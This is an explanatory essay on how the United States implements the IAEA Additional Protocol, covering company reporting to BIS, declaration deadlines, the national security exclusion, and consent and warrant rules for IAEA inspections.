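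Even a report with little detail can reveal something a company wants to keep secret. A start-up working on a new way to enrich uranium with lasers, for example, may mind a great deal if competitors learn that it has moved from a feasibility study to a prototype. Leaving the results out of the report doesn't hide that progress, so the company has to rely on the government and the IAEA to keep the report confidential.

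Manufacturers disclose even less about their technology. A company that makes 41,300 kilograms of zirconium tubes in a year enters the code for that activity, identifies the building, and gives its approximate production. Under the handbook's instructions, companies round to the nearest ten, but the rounding in its examples is coarser, with 15,782 becoming 16,000. If the company followed those examples, it would report 41,000 kilograms. It would not disclose its customers, its prices, or how it makes the tubes.

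A rounded number still shows whether a country makes ten centrifuge rotors a year or ten thousand. That difference in scale matters to someone looking for signs of a weapons program. Form AP-5 doesn't include the rotors' dimensions, which would be much more sensitive.

A mine operator reports the mine's type, status, production capacity and actual production. The treaty requires the United States to declare annual production to the IAEA only as a national total, but the government must provide an individual mine's production if the IAEA asks for it.

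### Finding out whether a duty exists

Except for imports, firms and universities must work out for themselves whether they have anything to report. Uranium mine operators can hardly overlook the possibility, but the person who signs a large university's report may not know about work in a laboratory across campus. The university needs a way for researchers to tell the official in charge about such work, and the researchers need to know that it might have to be reported.

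To make the reporting rules better known, BIS issued a short bulletin for researchers when the Regulations came out. *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008) names colleges and universities among those that must report and sets out the exemptions. The handbook has a flow chart that leads from a description of the work to the right form, and there is a telephone number for questions.

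An organization can ask BIS for an "activity determination", a written ruling on whether its work is reportable. The request must include the date, the organization's name and address, a contact, and a description of the activity. BIS replies within 10 business days, according to eCFR's *Assistance in determining your obligations*. Reports are due at the end of January, so an organization with doubts about the previous year's work should ask by around the middle of the month, preferably earlier.

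If the description in a request is too vague, BIS sends the request back and identifies what is missing. A firm with secrets may therefore have to tell BIS more to find out whether it must report than it would have to put in the report itself. The theorist could describe her project on Form AP-4 in two sentences, but to get a ruling on whether it is still basic research, she would probably have to explain what the model does and what she intends to do with it.

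The rules on determinations don't state whether an answer binds BIS later. In practice, a written answer that a firm need not report should still protect the firm well. If the firm described its work honestly and the work hasn't changed, it would be very hard to show that the firm willfully failed to report.

A firm that is unsure whether it must report can also simply submit a report. If BIS finds that none of the information was required, it explains its decision to the firm and keeps a copy of the explanation, but it doesn't process the report or keep a record of it. For the graphite company, this may be easier than writing a request for a ruling, and it leads to much the same result. Reporting too much therefore has little downside, and a cautious organization has little reason to withhold a report because it is unsure.

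BIS doesn't offer a public collection of past answers. In 2008 it reserved Part 787 of the federal code for interpretations of the Regulations, but it does not seem to have used that part by 2017, when that year's edition still defined the Regulations as Parts 781 to 786. A determination therefore helps the organization that asked for it, but another university with almost the same project has to notice the problem and ask again.

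## How company reports become a national declaration

The US government has to send its declaration to the IAEA by 15 May, three and a half months after company reports are due on 31 January. Between those dates, BIS combines the reports, other agencies review them, and Congress gets 60 days' notice of any new entries.

### Reports and their deadlines

Suppose the company making zirconium tubes opened its factory in March 2026. It must send BIS an initial report postmarked by 31 January 2027. BIS then assigns the factory a reporting code, which normally stays the same if the factory gets a new owner.

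In later years, the company sends an annual update on the same forms. It can send a shorter "no changes report" if everything is the same except the dates and the official who signs. A manufacturer can rarely do this, because its output varies from year to year, but a university whose research project continues may do it more often. If the company stops making the tubes, it sends one last update for that year.

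Companies submit the no changes report on Form AP-17, according to the deadline table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Deadlines for Submission of Reports and Amendments*. The table also covers reports that companies submit only when a particular event occurs.

| Report | Due date |
|---|---|
| Initial report | 31 January after the year in which the activity began |
| Annual update or no changes report | 31 January each year |
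| Amended report | 30 days after the company finds an error, changes its contacts or owner, or gets a letter from BIS following an inspectors' visit |
| Import confirmation | 30 days after BIS asks |
| Supplemental information | 15 days after BIS asks |

Exporters of listed equipment report within 15 days of the end of each quarter, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### Corrections that arrive too late

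A company can wait until its next annual update to correct minor typing errors in its latest report, but it must file an amended report for larger errors. When a factory is sold, the seller and the buyer must each notify BIS before the sale or within 30 days after it. They must also tell BIS who will report for the year of the sale. If the buyer reports for the whole year, it must obtain the seller's records for the months before the sale.

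BIS doesn't forward changes of owner or contact details to the IAEA. It keeps them for its own use, for example to know whom to call when inspectors want to visit.

Corrections to the reported activities would be useful to the IAEA, but they usually come too late to be included in the declaration. Suppose the zirconium company discovers on 20 March 2027 that it reported only half of its production. It has until 19 April to send an amended report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), almost four weeks before the declaration is due. But in a rule it proposed in December 2021, BIS said it generally could not process amended reports in time. Agencies review the contents of the declaration only once a year, and BIS did not consider it practical to send corrections to the IAEA separately. The IAEA would therefore receive the wrong figure even though the company had met its deadline.

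BIS's 2023 supporting statement lists "amended declarations" among the documents that the United States must send to the IAEA, but the country's yearly procedure generally can't deliver these corrections. A company still benefits from correcting its report promptly, because doing so is good evidence that the error wasn't willful.

### Six weeks to review new entries

In 2021, BIS was still processing all the reports by hand. It combines them with information from other government agencies and drafts the declaration. If something is unclear, BIS, the NRC, or the Defense or Energy Department can contact the company directly. The agencies then review the draft, partly to check for anything that should be left out under the national security exclusion. Once they approve it, BIS delivers it to the IAEA.

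Before that happens, the president must notify Congress of some of the changes. Section 271 of the Act required the president to send Congress a list of everything in the first declaration at least 60 days before the IAEA received the declaration. Section 272 sets the same notice period for revisions, but the list need only cover the sites, locations, facilities and activities that the president intends to add or remove. It would include the new zirconium factory but not an established factory that had doubled its output.

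Under section 273, the president must give the reasons for each addition or removal. The president must also certify that every agency with a national security interest in an entry has examined it, and that measures are in place to protect information of direct national security significance during an inspection. These sections don't give Congress a vote. Members who objected to an entry would have to pass a new law or persuade the administration to drop it.

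The Model Additional Protocol sets 15 May as the date for yearly updates. The American text is "virtually identical" to the Model apart from its national security provisions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, so the same date applies to the United States. Counting back 60 days gives this calendar for 2027:

- 31 January: company reports are due.
- 16 March: the list of additions and removals must reach Congress.
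- 15 May: the declaration must reach the IAEA.

The government therefore has 44 days to prepare the list for Congress. In that time, BIS has to receive the reports, ask companies about anything unclear, and get every agency with a security interest to examine the new entries. The president's report and certificate also have to be ready. Some company reports can arrive several days into this period, because a report mailed on 31 January counts as on time.

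The schedule is tightest for new entries, which probably need the most scrutiny because the agencies haven't examined them before. For entries already in the declaration, the agencies can keep checking figures until May.

A late report can therefore do harm even though the fine for it is small. If the zirconium company sent its first report on 2 March, the agencies would have only two weeks to examine the factory before the list was due. If they couldn't finish, the government would have to leave the factory off the list until the following year or submit the addition late.

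Even when everyone reports on time, the information can be more than 16 months old when it reaches Vienna. A research project that began on 1 January 2026 would first appear in the May 2027 declaration. This delay is tolerable for mines and factories, which change slowly. An AI developer can train, release and replace a model in less time, so the same schedule would work badly for AI.

### The draft that Congress published

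The first notice to Congress led to a leak. In 2009, the White House sent Congress the entire draft declaration, with a detailed description of each entry. This was more than the list, reasons and certificate that the Act requires. The draft carried the IAEA classification "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". On 7 May, the Government Printing Office put the 266-page document on its website (NRC, 2010).

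GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that several offices contributed to the mistake. The House Parliamentarian and the Clerk's Office wrongly decided that the printing office could publish the document. Their officials weren't familiar with the label "Sensitive but Unclassified" and didn't know how to protect information marked with it. The printing office proofread the document without raising any concern.

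Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. GAO still wanted the agencies and Congress to fix the problems as soon as possible, because the government must prepare a new declaration every year. The NRC agreed with GAO's recommendations.

The companies in the draft could not have prevented the leak. The Act exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption did not help because the document became public without such a request. A bare list of names with short reasons would have met the Act's requirements and revealed much less.

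### When the IAEA asks a question

The IAEA may find part of the declaration unclear or inconsistent with its other information. For example, its staff might read in a published paper that the university tested centrifuges in a building the declaration doesn't list. The IAEA would then ask the US government about the discrepancy, and BIS would write to the university.

The university then has 15 calendar days to answer, unless BIS sets a different deadline, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary access*. It must use Form AP-15 to supply all the information BIS requests, and include new copies of the certification and contact forms. If the tests had just moved to another building, the answer could be a sentence or two.

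The IAEA normally gives the government a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion or asking to visit. This protects companies and universities from visits over mistakes they could clear up on paper. But the IAEA can ask for access sooner if it, rather than the US government, judges that waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone could remove equipment in the meantime.

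Uranium mines have less protection from IAEA visits. The IAEA can ask to visit a declared mine to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity, even if it has no question about the declaration. It can do so only selectively, because the treaty bans systematic checks.

The 15-day deadline applies only to the company or university. These rules set no deadline for BIS to pass on the IAEA's question or send back the answer. The government would presumably also need to check the answer for information it wants to withhold, so the IAEA could wait considerably longer than 15 days.

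### Compliance reviews and records

BIS can check a report without waiting for a question from the IAEA, by sending a compliance review on research, manufacturing or mining to any company or university that the Regulations cover. The recipient has 30 days to respond and can request one extension, but it must do so before the deadline and explain why it needs more time. If it can't provide some of the information, it must fully explain why, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information Regarding Reporting Requirements and Procedures*.

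These reviews happen "periodically", with no fixed time each year, so a review could find an error after the United States has sent its declaration to the IAEA in Vienna.

A review is useful only if the company still has its records. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to keep the material it used to prepare a report until three years after the report's due date or submission date, whichever is later. The zirconium company would have to keep the records behind its first report until 31 January 2030. If it submitted the report late, on 2 March 2027, it would have to keep them until 2 March 2030.

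The company can keep electronic copies instead of originals, but it must be able to print them. The records must be at the factory or accessible from it, so that they are available when inspectors visit. If BIS asks to see the records, the company must let BIS copy them and, if necessary, provide staff who know where to find them. Once BIS or another authorized agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission.

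Keeping records for three years may not be enough for a long project. Suppose the university describes its centrifuge work in an initial report and then sends "no changes" reports for the next five years. Those reports all rely on the original description, but the three-year period for keeping the initial report's records will end before the last of them is sent. The university could argue that it no longer needs to keep those records, while BIS could argue that they also support the latest "no changes" report. The rules don't address this case, so the university would be wise to keep the records until three years after its last report on the project.

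The rules are also little help in checking an organization that has never reported. They require organizations to keep the material they used to prepare a report, so one that wrongly concluded it had nothing to report may have kept very little.

### Still on paper in 2026

BIS planned to replace the paper forms with a website, the Additional Protocol Reporting System (APRS). The name appeared in a GAO list of abbreviations at least as early as 2009. In December 2021, BIS proposed requiring everyone who reports under its own Regulations to use the website. NRC licensees could have used it or stayed with paper.

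Under the proposal, each organization would have appointed an administrator to open an account and decide who could enter and submit information. The system would have let users copy earlier information into a new report, which BIS expected to save time and reduce errors. It would not have changed the kind of information companies report.

BIS also wanted the proposed rule to fix some older problems. The rule would have abolished amended reports and had companies send corrections on Form AP-15 instead, still within 30 days. This would have simplified the paperwork, but the yearly review would still have kept most corrections from reaching the IAEA promptly. The rule would also have made the Regulations match the reporting form on uranium mines, by removing the "suspended" category and using "closed-down" for a mine that has stopped producing but still has its essential equipment.

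In 2023, BIS expected to open APRS to the public by the end of 2024. Using it still wasn't compulsory in September 2026, when the Regulations still required reports by fax, hand delivery, courier or mail. In August 2026, the deadline table still included amended reports, which also indicates that BIS had not put its proposal into effect.

APRS may not be running even for voluntary use. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still asked companies on its Additional Protocol page to mail in their forms, and the page didn't mention APRS. BIS could be testing the system with a few companies, but there is no public sign of this. A company preparing its January 2027 report should therefore plan to fill in the PDF forms, print them and mail them to Washington.

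## The national security exclusion

The United States can remove anything it considers too sensitive from its declaration before sending it to the IAEA, and it can refuse to let inspectors visit. Both powers come from Article 1.b of the Additional Protocol, under which the United States applies the whole treaty except where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated places or information.

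### What Article 1.b allows

Article 1.b covers much more than weapons plants. An office can qualify for exclusion if it holds papers about a secret program, and a civil workshop can qualify if inspectors could see a secret project from its doorway. The United States can exclude a single detail or a whole site.

Neither the treaty nor the Act defines "direct national security significance", so its meaning depends on the agencies that apply it. Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted the treaty with an analysis of each article, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which leaves decisions about the exclusion to the "sole discretion" of the United States. Ambassador Brill wrote to the IAEA the same year that such decisions were not subject to "interpretation by, or justification to, any other party". The IAEA therefore has no right to an explanation if it notices that an entry is missing.

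The IAEA never answered the letter. Staff of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations asked officials in Washington and Vienna about it and found no sign of a negative reaction. The IAEA's silence is weak evidence that it agreed, but it had signed a treaty containing Article 1.b four years earlier.

Inside the US government, the department whose secret is at stake decides whether to use the exclusion. Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate committee that any agency with a security interest could invoke it, even at a place another agency was responsible for. The Defense Department can therefore exclude a factory that reports to Commerce. This makes sense because Commerce may not know the secret, but it also gives the decision to the department with the most reason to be cautious.

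### How it differs from other protections

Three other rules also keep information from inspectors or the public, but they work differently.

| Protection | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion | Activities of direct national security significance, and associated places and information | The United States omits the entry or refuses the visit |
| Managed access | Secrets at places that inspectors visit | The visit goes ahead with limits |
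| Ban on sharing classified information | Nuclear weapons data and other classified information | The government may not give it to the IAEA |
| Protection of trade secrets | Confidential business information | The activity stays in the declaration, but the government and the IAEA keep the details confidential |

Managed access is the milder alternative to exclusion. Article 1.c lets the United States use it to protect national security. Article 7 lets every country with a protocol use it to protect trade secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a weapon. Susan Burk of the State Department told the Senate committee that treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention rely on similar limits to protect American secrets. The Additional Protocol also lets the United States refuse access entirely.

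An agency can decide not to use the national security exclusion, but it has less choice about sharing classified information. Under section 261, nothing in the Act permits the government to give the IAEA "Restricted Data", a legal category that includes information on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, or other classified information.

The exclusion is also broader than the ban, because it can cover unclassified information. For example, a small laboratory's address may not be secret, but it could help someone locate a secret project.

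Trade secrets alone don't justify an exclusion. Peter Lichtenbaum, then an assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate committee that the United States had no greater right than other countries to protect confidential business information. A start-up worried about competitors can ask for managed access during a visit, but it can't ask to be left out of the declaration. Linton Brooks, whose agency ran the nuclear weapons complex, made a similar point about paperwork, telling the senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption".

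### What Congress added

Article 1.b allows the United States to use the national security exclusion but does not require it to. In section 261, the U.S. Congress made the exclusion mandatory for some places. The government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department location, site or facility of direct national security significance, or open it to inspection under the Protocol. It also may not provide information of direct national security significance about places associated with the two departments' activities.

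The Act doesn't specify who decides whether a place has direct significance, so an agency can still declare one of its buildings if it concludes the building has none. The main effect of section 261 is probably to rule out diplomatic gestures. If a president wanted to open a sensitive weapons plant under the Protocol to encourage another country to do the same, Congress would first have to change the law.

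A laboratory may have no defense work when it is first declared and take on a secret project two years later. Section 262 therefore requires the president to assess, at least every five years, whether information of direct national security significance is still safe at every place open to inspection. Agencies can also reassess a place whenever its circumstances change.

The same section requires government staff to accompany inspectors at all times. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. The government could already reject individual inspectors, and Esper testified in 2004 that it had rejected about ten in the previous decade.

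Congress was strictest about environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil or water and testing it for traces of nuclear work. According to Burk's testimony, samples taken in North Korea in 1992 showed that the country had left important plutonium work out of its declarations. More recently, samples had revealed enriched uranium in Iran after the country denied enriching any. A method this sensitive could also pick up traces of American weapons work.

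Section 252 covers sampling over a wide area, and section 253 covers sampling at a particular location. Under both, the United States may not permit the sampling unless the president determines, and reports to Congress, that three conditions hold:

- The sampling is necessary to make the IAEA better at detecting undeclared nuclear activities in countries without nuclear weapons.
- It will not give the IAEA access to locations, activities or information of direct national security significance.
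- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself asked for the sampling.

Section 254 narrows the meaning of "necessary". The president can't rely on the argument that American cooperation would set "a good example" or help build political support for sampling elsewhere. Congress excluded these reasons for sampling even though it justified the Protocol as a whole by the encouragement it might give other countries.

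A technical reason could still qualify. For example, the IAEA might have a new method for detecting enrichment and need to test it near a plant whose operations it already understood. If no suitable plant existed elsewhere, the president could reasonably call the test necessary. Taking the same samples to make another government feel less singled out would not qualify.

These sections seem to forbid more than Article 1.b lets the United States refuse. Suppose the IAEA asked to take samples at a warehouse with no connection to defense, to settle a question about the declaration. The treaty exclusion wouldn't apply, because there would be no secret to protect. But the president would still have to determine that the sampling was necessary to improve detection in other countries, which would be difficult for a single American warehouse.

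If the United States can't provide access to a place like this, the treaty requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way, perhaps by supplying records. It is unclear whether a country counts as unable to provide access when its own law prevents it.

### A defense contractor that has to report

The Defense Department's current rules are in *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), Instruction 2060.03, which replaced a 2008 version. The department declares none of its own activities. Under the instruction, it mostly checks what Commerce, the Energy Department and the NRC plan to declare.

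The instruction defines "direct national security significance" so broadly that almost anything the department does could fit. It covers current and former activities associated with military, national security or homeland defense capability, including training, supply, infrastructure and personnel. The related information can be classified or unclassified.

Suppose the company that makes zirconium tubes also has a Defense Department research contract. In a laboratory beside its factory, it develops materials for a small reactor that could power remote bases. Its first report on the tube factory is due on 31 January 2027.

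The contract should contain the clause in the Department of Defense's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractors Activities are Subject* (2009). Under this clause, a contractor that has to report under the Additional Protocol must immediately notify in writing its program manager, the official who runs the defense project. The company must state where the laboratory is in relation to the factory, and whether the two are close enough for a visit to reveal the defense work.

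The program manager can then either carry out a security assessment or send the department's treaty office a written justification for an exclusion. An assessment determines whether inspectors could visit the factory and what precautions that would require. If the manager chooses an assessment, the department must give the company at least 30 days' notice, and the company must let the assessors in.

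The company would do better to send the notice before the report is due. If it waited until 31 January 2027 to notify the manager, and the manager replied the same day, the assessment could start on 2 March at the earliest. The list of new entries must reach Congress by 16 March, so the department would have at most two weeks to inspect the premises and reach a decision.

The department also receives the company's entry from Commerce in the draft declaration. An official called the Nuclear Treaty Manager sends the draft entries to the military services and other parts of the department, which have 60 calendar days to identify anything they want to exclude. They must finish before the updates go to Congress. Even if they received the entries on 31 January, 60 days would take them to 1 April, so they can't use the full period for a new factory.

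If an agency lacks the information it needs about an entry, it must exclude the entry until it has that information. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, since an agency can add an entry the next year but can't undo a disclosure to the IAEA. It also means the declaration can omit a harmless civil factory because its report was vague or someone answered a question late.

If the department decides against an exclusion, the factory goes into the declaration, and the company must use managed access to protect the laboratory during any visit. If it decides on one, the company must not let IAEA inspectors in. Refusing them would not break the Act, which punishes people only for blocking visits that the US government has authorized.

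In both cases, the company must send its report to Commerce on time, and the clause doesn't allow it to wait for the Defense Department's answer. Commerce therefore learns about the factory even if the IAEA never does. The company should, however, leave classified information out of the report.

The department can also exclude the factory later, for a fixed period or indefinitely, if the laboratory takes on more sensitive work in 2028. The Act still requires 60 days' notice to Congress before a revised declaration removes the entry, but the United States can refuse visits in the meantime.

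The department can use the exclusion even after inspectors have arrived. Its representatives on the American escort team must first try to protect the secret through managed access. If that won't work and there is no time to settle the matter with other agencies, they must apply the exclusion until someone resolves the disagreement.

The contract clause doesn't cover all defense work. Under the Department of Defense's *Contract clause*, officials use it in research contracts and major acquisition programs that involve fissionable or other radiological source materials, or technology directly related to nuclear power. If the zirconium company's laboratory made radar parts instead of reactor materials, the radar contract wouldn't need the clause. The clause then wouldn't require the company to warn the department about its report, and reviewers would have to notice the problem in the draft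 declaration.

The Department of Defense proposed the clause in August 2008 and received no comments, according to its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol* (2009).

### Mixed buildings, old weapons sites and revealing suppliers

The zirconium company's case is fairly simple because the factory and the laboratory are separate. If the company moved the laboratory into the factory, managed access might still be enough. The company could lock the laboratory, cover its equipment and keep inspectors on the production floor. The Defense Department's instruction calls for managed access "to the maximum extent possible" before an exclusion.

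Covering equipment doesn't help if the layout of the room is itself secret. The Department of the Navy (2018) gives the example of the spaces that hold a ship's nuclear propulsion plant. Their design and configuration are classified, so anyone who enters learns something secret even if every machine is covered. The Navy therefore refuses access to these spaces.

If the company's laboratory had the same problem, and inspectors couldn't visit the factory without seeing the laboratory, the United States would have to exclude the factory too. It couldn't declare the tubes and refuse all visits, because it has told the IAEA that it will declare only activities it can give inspectors enough access to verify. As Brooks put it, "If we can't provide access, we won't declare the activity." The United States can therefore leave ordinary civil work out of its declaration because of other work nearby.

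Section 261 applies to both current and former places, but only if they are of direct national security significance. A former weapons plant that now does only civil work could qualify for the declaration if its past no longer revealed anything important. The Department of Defense's *National security exclusion* requires officials to consider former activities because information about a program can remain secret after the program ends.

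The United States can also separate one part of a weapons site from the rest. Under the older safeguards agreement, the IAEA had inspected surplus weapons material at Energy Department sites every month since 1994, including at Y-12 in Tennessee, which was still part of the weapons complex. Brooks reported no significant problems with these inspections. But sampling can also reveal past work, because dust can preserve traces of it for decades. Brill's letter ruled out location-specific sampling at every current or former site in the nuclear weapons production complex.

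The hardest case is a commercial supplier with nothing secret on its premises except its list of customers. Suppose a company makes reactor-grade graphite and sells nearly all of it to a secret military program. Its report to Commerce doesn't name the buyer, but the production figure is still a good estimate of how much graphite the program uses.

A visit could reveal more. The Act generally keeps sales and marketing data out of inspections but makes an exception for shipment data, and a shipping record may contain the program's address. Lichtenbaum told the Senate committee that merely identifying certain companies and their locations might require an exclusion for commercial activities. The graphite company would be an example. An AI developer that sold computing services to a secret program could pose the same problem.

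The graphite company may not know that it has a problem. If the program buys through a dealer, the company has no defense contract and no program manager to notify. Only officials inside the program can recognize the company's name in the draft declaration, so the draft has to reach someone who knows about the program. Esper promised that the department would evaluate entries individually and in combination, which could help in such cases.

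It is also hard to tell where the exclusion should stop. If the graphite supplier counts as "associated" with the program, the company that supplies its electricity arguably does too. Neither the treaty nor the Act draws a line, so in practice the only limit is the restraint of the officials who apply the exclusion. The word "direct" doesn't help much, because it describes the importance of the secret program rather than the supplier's connection to it.

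If the graphite company appears in the declaration for six years and then vanishes, the IAEA may wonder why, and the removal could draw attention to the connection it was meant to hide. The safest time to exclude a company is therefore before it first appears in a declaration, which gives agencies another reason to exclude too much at the start.

### Does the declaration still have value?

If the United States can leave out anything it likes, without giving reasons, it may seem pointless to send the IAEA a declaration at all. The argument for this view has three premises:

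1. A declaration is useful only if the IAEA can find out whether something is missing from it.
2. The United States can omit whatever it considers to be of direct national security significance, and nobody outside the government can review the decision.
3. The IAEA therefore can't distinguish a justified omission from a mistake, or from an omission that merely saves someone trouble.

The second premise is largely correct. The IAEA can't challenge an exclusion, and Congress can't easily review one. The list the president sends to Congress covers places added to or removed from the declaration, but not places that agencies excluded before they entered it. In 2004 the Senate committee saw a classified study of the principles behind the exclusion, but it couldn't tell from the principles alone how agencies apply them.

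The third premise mostly follows. The IAEA has some independent information, such as other countries' records of their exports to the United States, and might notice that a factory is missing from the US declaration. In a country without nuclear weapons, it could then press for an explanation or ask to take samples there. It can also ask in the United States, but the government can refuse on security grounds without giving details.

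Defenders of the exclusion argue that a declaration needs to be complete only if it is meant to show that a country has no secret nuclear program, and that the American declaration was never meant to show this. The administration told the Senate committee that letting the IAEA verify completeness was "not the purpose" of the Protocol in nuclear-weapon states.

This reply is convincing about weapons work. An inspector who found an undeclared weapons laboratory in New Mexico would learn nothing important, since everyone knows such laboratories exist. The individual entries also still have some value. Because the United States promises to declare only what inspectors can verify, the IAEA can check whether a declared factory makes what the government says it makes, but not whether the list of factories is complete.

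But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The United States accepted the Protocol partly to show that other countries' nuclear industries wouldn't be at a disadvantage, so it matters whether the declaration covers nearly all of the American civil industry. If agencies used the exclusion to spare ordinary companies the trouble of inspections, foreign competitors would have a fair complaint but no way of finding out.

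Brooks's assurance that the exclusion was not for inconvenience addresses this worry, but it is only a promise. The Defense Department's rules give some reason to doubt it, since they combine a very broad definition with automatic exclusion when information is missing. These rules need not reflect a wish to help companies, because even officials acting in good faith would tend to exclude too much. They would get into much more trouble for revealing a secret than for leaving out a harmless factory.

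A modest remedy, which the Act doesn't require, would be to give Congress a classified count of the civil activities each agency excluded, with a short reason for each. This would reveal nothing to the IAEA, but it would let someone outside the agencies notice if the numbers grew.

Another worry is that other countries might copy the exclusion. If a country suspected of seeking weapons could declare its laboratories off limits, the Protocol would be useless in the countries where it matters most. Brooks testified that the United States has this right because it is a nuclear-weapon state, and that countries without nuclear weapons must accept the Model Protocol, which has no such exclusion. Those countries can complain that this is unfair, but the NPT already contains the same inequality.

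## Inspectors on private premises: consent, warrants and trade secrets

When the United States doesn't use the exclusion, it has to give the IAEA access to the places in its declaration. Many of these places belong to companies and universities, which never signed the treaty and have constitutional rights against government searches. The Act therefore requires the owner's consent or a judge's warrant for a visit, except for some visits at very short notice.

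### Why the treaty is not enough

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. A treaty can't override it. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of civilians overseas, four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and the Court has since treated this as settled.

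A court would probably treat a visit by IAEA inspectors as a government search under the Fourth Amendment, because the American government authorizes each visit, its officials escort the inspectors, and its courts can compel a company to let them in. Congress also wrote the Act as if these visits were government searches. One could still argue that the amendment doesn't apply to the inspectors, since it restrains only the American government.

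The law on inspecting businesses grew out of disputes over housing, fire and workplace safety. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco man refused to let housing inspectors into his premises without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant and that the city couldn't punish him for doing so. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, it extended the rule to a locked commercial warehouse.

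The Court also made these warrants, called administrative warrants, easier to get than a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an electrical and plumbing contractor in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but said he could get it by showing either that there was specific evidence of a violation or that the agency had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral sources, such as how workers in an industry are spread across an area.

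### From notice to findings

Suppose the zirconium tube company's declared production looks too low to the IAEA, given the number of tubes other countries have imported. If the US government's explanation doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA can request a visit to the company with at least 24 hours' notice.

BIS must then notify the company in writing as soon as possible. The notice states the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose this factory, what the inspectors plan to do, when they will arrive and how long they expect to stay. It also gives their names and titles. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS sends the notice by fax and can post it at the premises if it can't reach anyone in charge.

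The company has four hours from receiving the notice to say whether it consents. If it doesn't answer in time, BIS seeks a warrant, as it would after a refusal. The company can also ask for an advance team of officials to help it prepare at no charge, though the team may not be available with only a day's notice.

The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the premises can consent to an inspection, and whoever does so vouches for their own authority to give consent. A company should therefore decide in advance who may consent or refuse. Otherwise a night-shift supervisor might have to choose between admitting international inspectors and making the government go to court.

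Before the inspectors arrive, the company must look for anything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. It must point out such technology to the host team, the American officials who accompany the inspectors. The inspectors can't access it without government authorization.

On arrival, the inspectors and their escorts show their credentials, and the company gives a briefing of up to an hour. The briefing must cover the safety, environmental and security rules for visitors. The company can also use it to correct an outdated report or propose a route through the factory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*. A sensible route may let the inspectors answer the IAEA's question without passing the most sensitive machines.

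The inspectors can then look around, measure radiation, take other measurements that don't damage anything, and read relevant records. They can take environmental samples only with the president's approval. The leader of the host team, a Commerce Department official, decides whether each request falls within the treaty and consults the company about which areas the inspectors may see. The team tries to keep the visit within business hours, but the visit can run later.

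Inspectors can't remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. But the United States must also protect inspectors' free communication with their headquarters in Vienna, so an inspector could presumably call and describe a machine that he couldn't photograph.

The IAEA has 60 days after the visit to tell the United States what its inspectors did, and 30 days after reaching any findings to report them. It has no deadline for reaching those findings, so the company could wait much longer than three months for a result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forwards the final report to the company, which can comment on it. BIS considers these comments when it writes its own comments to the IAEA, and sends the company a letter about any follow-up, according to BIS's *Post complementary access activities*.

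The steps are similar for companies that the NRC licenses, but the NRC sends the notice and accompanies the inspectors. The Act's rules on consent and warrants apply to every location in the United States, whichever agency is in charge.

### Getting a warrant

If the company refuses, the government can submit an affidavit, a sworn written statement, to a federal judge or magistrate judge. The affidavit must state that the Protocol is in force, that the factory is subject to visits, and that the purpose of this visit fits the treaty. It must also list the areas, documents and items that the search will cover, and give the expected dates and times. Section 223 then requires one of two grounds for having selected the factory:

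- There is probable cause, from specific evidence, to believe that information the Regulations require is incorrect or incomplete, and that the factory contains evidence of this violation.
- The selection followed "a reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

The Supreme Court approved these two routes in *Barlow's*, in nearly the same words. Congress evidently wanted the warrants to survive a challenge.

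The first ground suits a visit about a discrepancy. If the university published a paper about testing centrifuges in a building that its report left out, the paper would be specific evidence that the report was incomplete. The import figures for zirconium tubes might also be enough if they clearly conflicted with the company's report.

The case is harder when the IAEA's evidence comes from another government that wants to keep its source secret. The Act requires the United States to give the judge "all appropriate information" about why the IAEA chose the location. If the IAEA won't share its reasons, the affidavit may contain little more than the IAEA's request, which is not evidence of an incorrect report.

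The neutral-plan ground for a warrant would suit uranium mines, which the IAEA can visit without first having a question about the declaration. But it is somewhat at odds with the treaty's ban on systematic checks. American courts trust a neutral plan because it leaves inspectors little discretion over whom to visit, while under the treaty the IAEA is supposed to use its discretion. One possible compromise is to choose one or two operating mines at random in a year. This would be neutral without covering every mine, though the IAEA might still find it too mechanical.

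Under the Act, warrant proceedings take place without the company unless the government asks otherwise, so the judge usually hears only the government's side. The judge must issue the warrant "promptly" if the affidavit contains everything the Act lists. But the Fourth Amendment still requires probable cause, so a judge shouldn't approve an affidavit that merely repeats the Act's wording.

The warrant has to name the IAEA inspectors and the government representatives who will show credentials, so a last-minute substitution could be a problem.

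A company might rationally insist on a warrant. If it consents, it agrees to open any area, item or record that the inspectors need for the authorized purpose, whereas a warrant limits the visit to a list that a judge has approved. But the government writes that list without the company's help, and insisting on a warrant may use up time that the company needs to prepare. Most companies would probably protect their trade secrets better by consenting and proposing a careful route for the inspectors.

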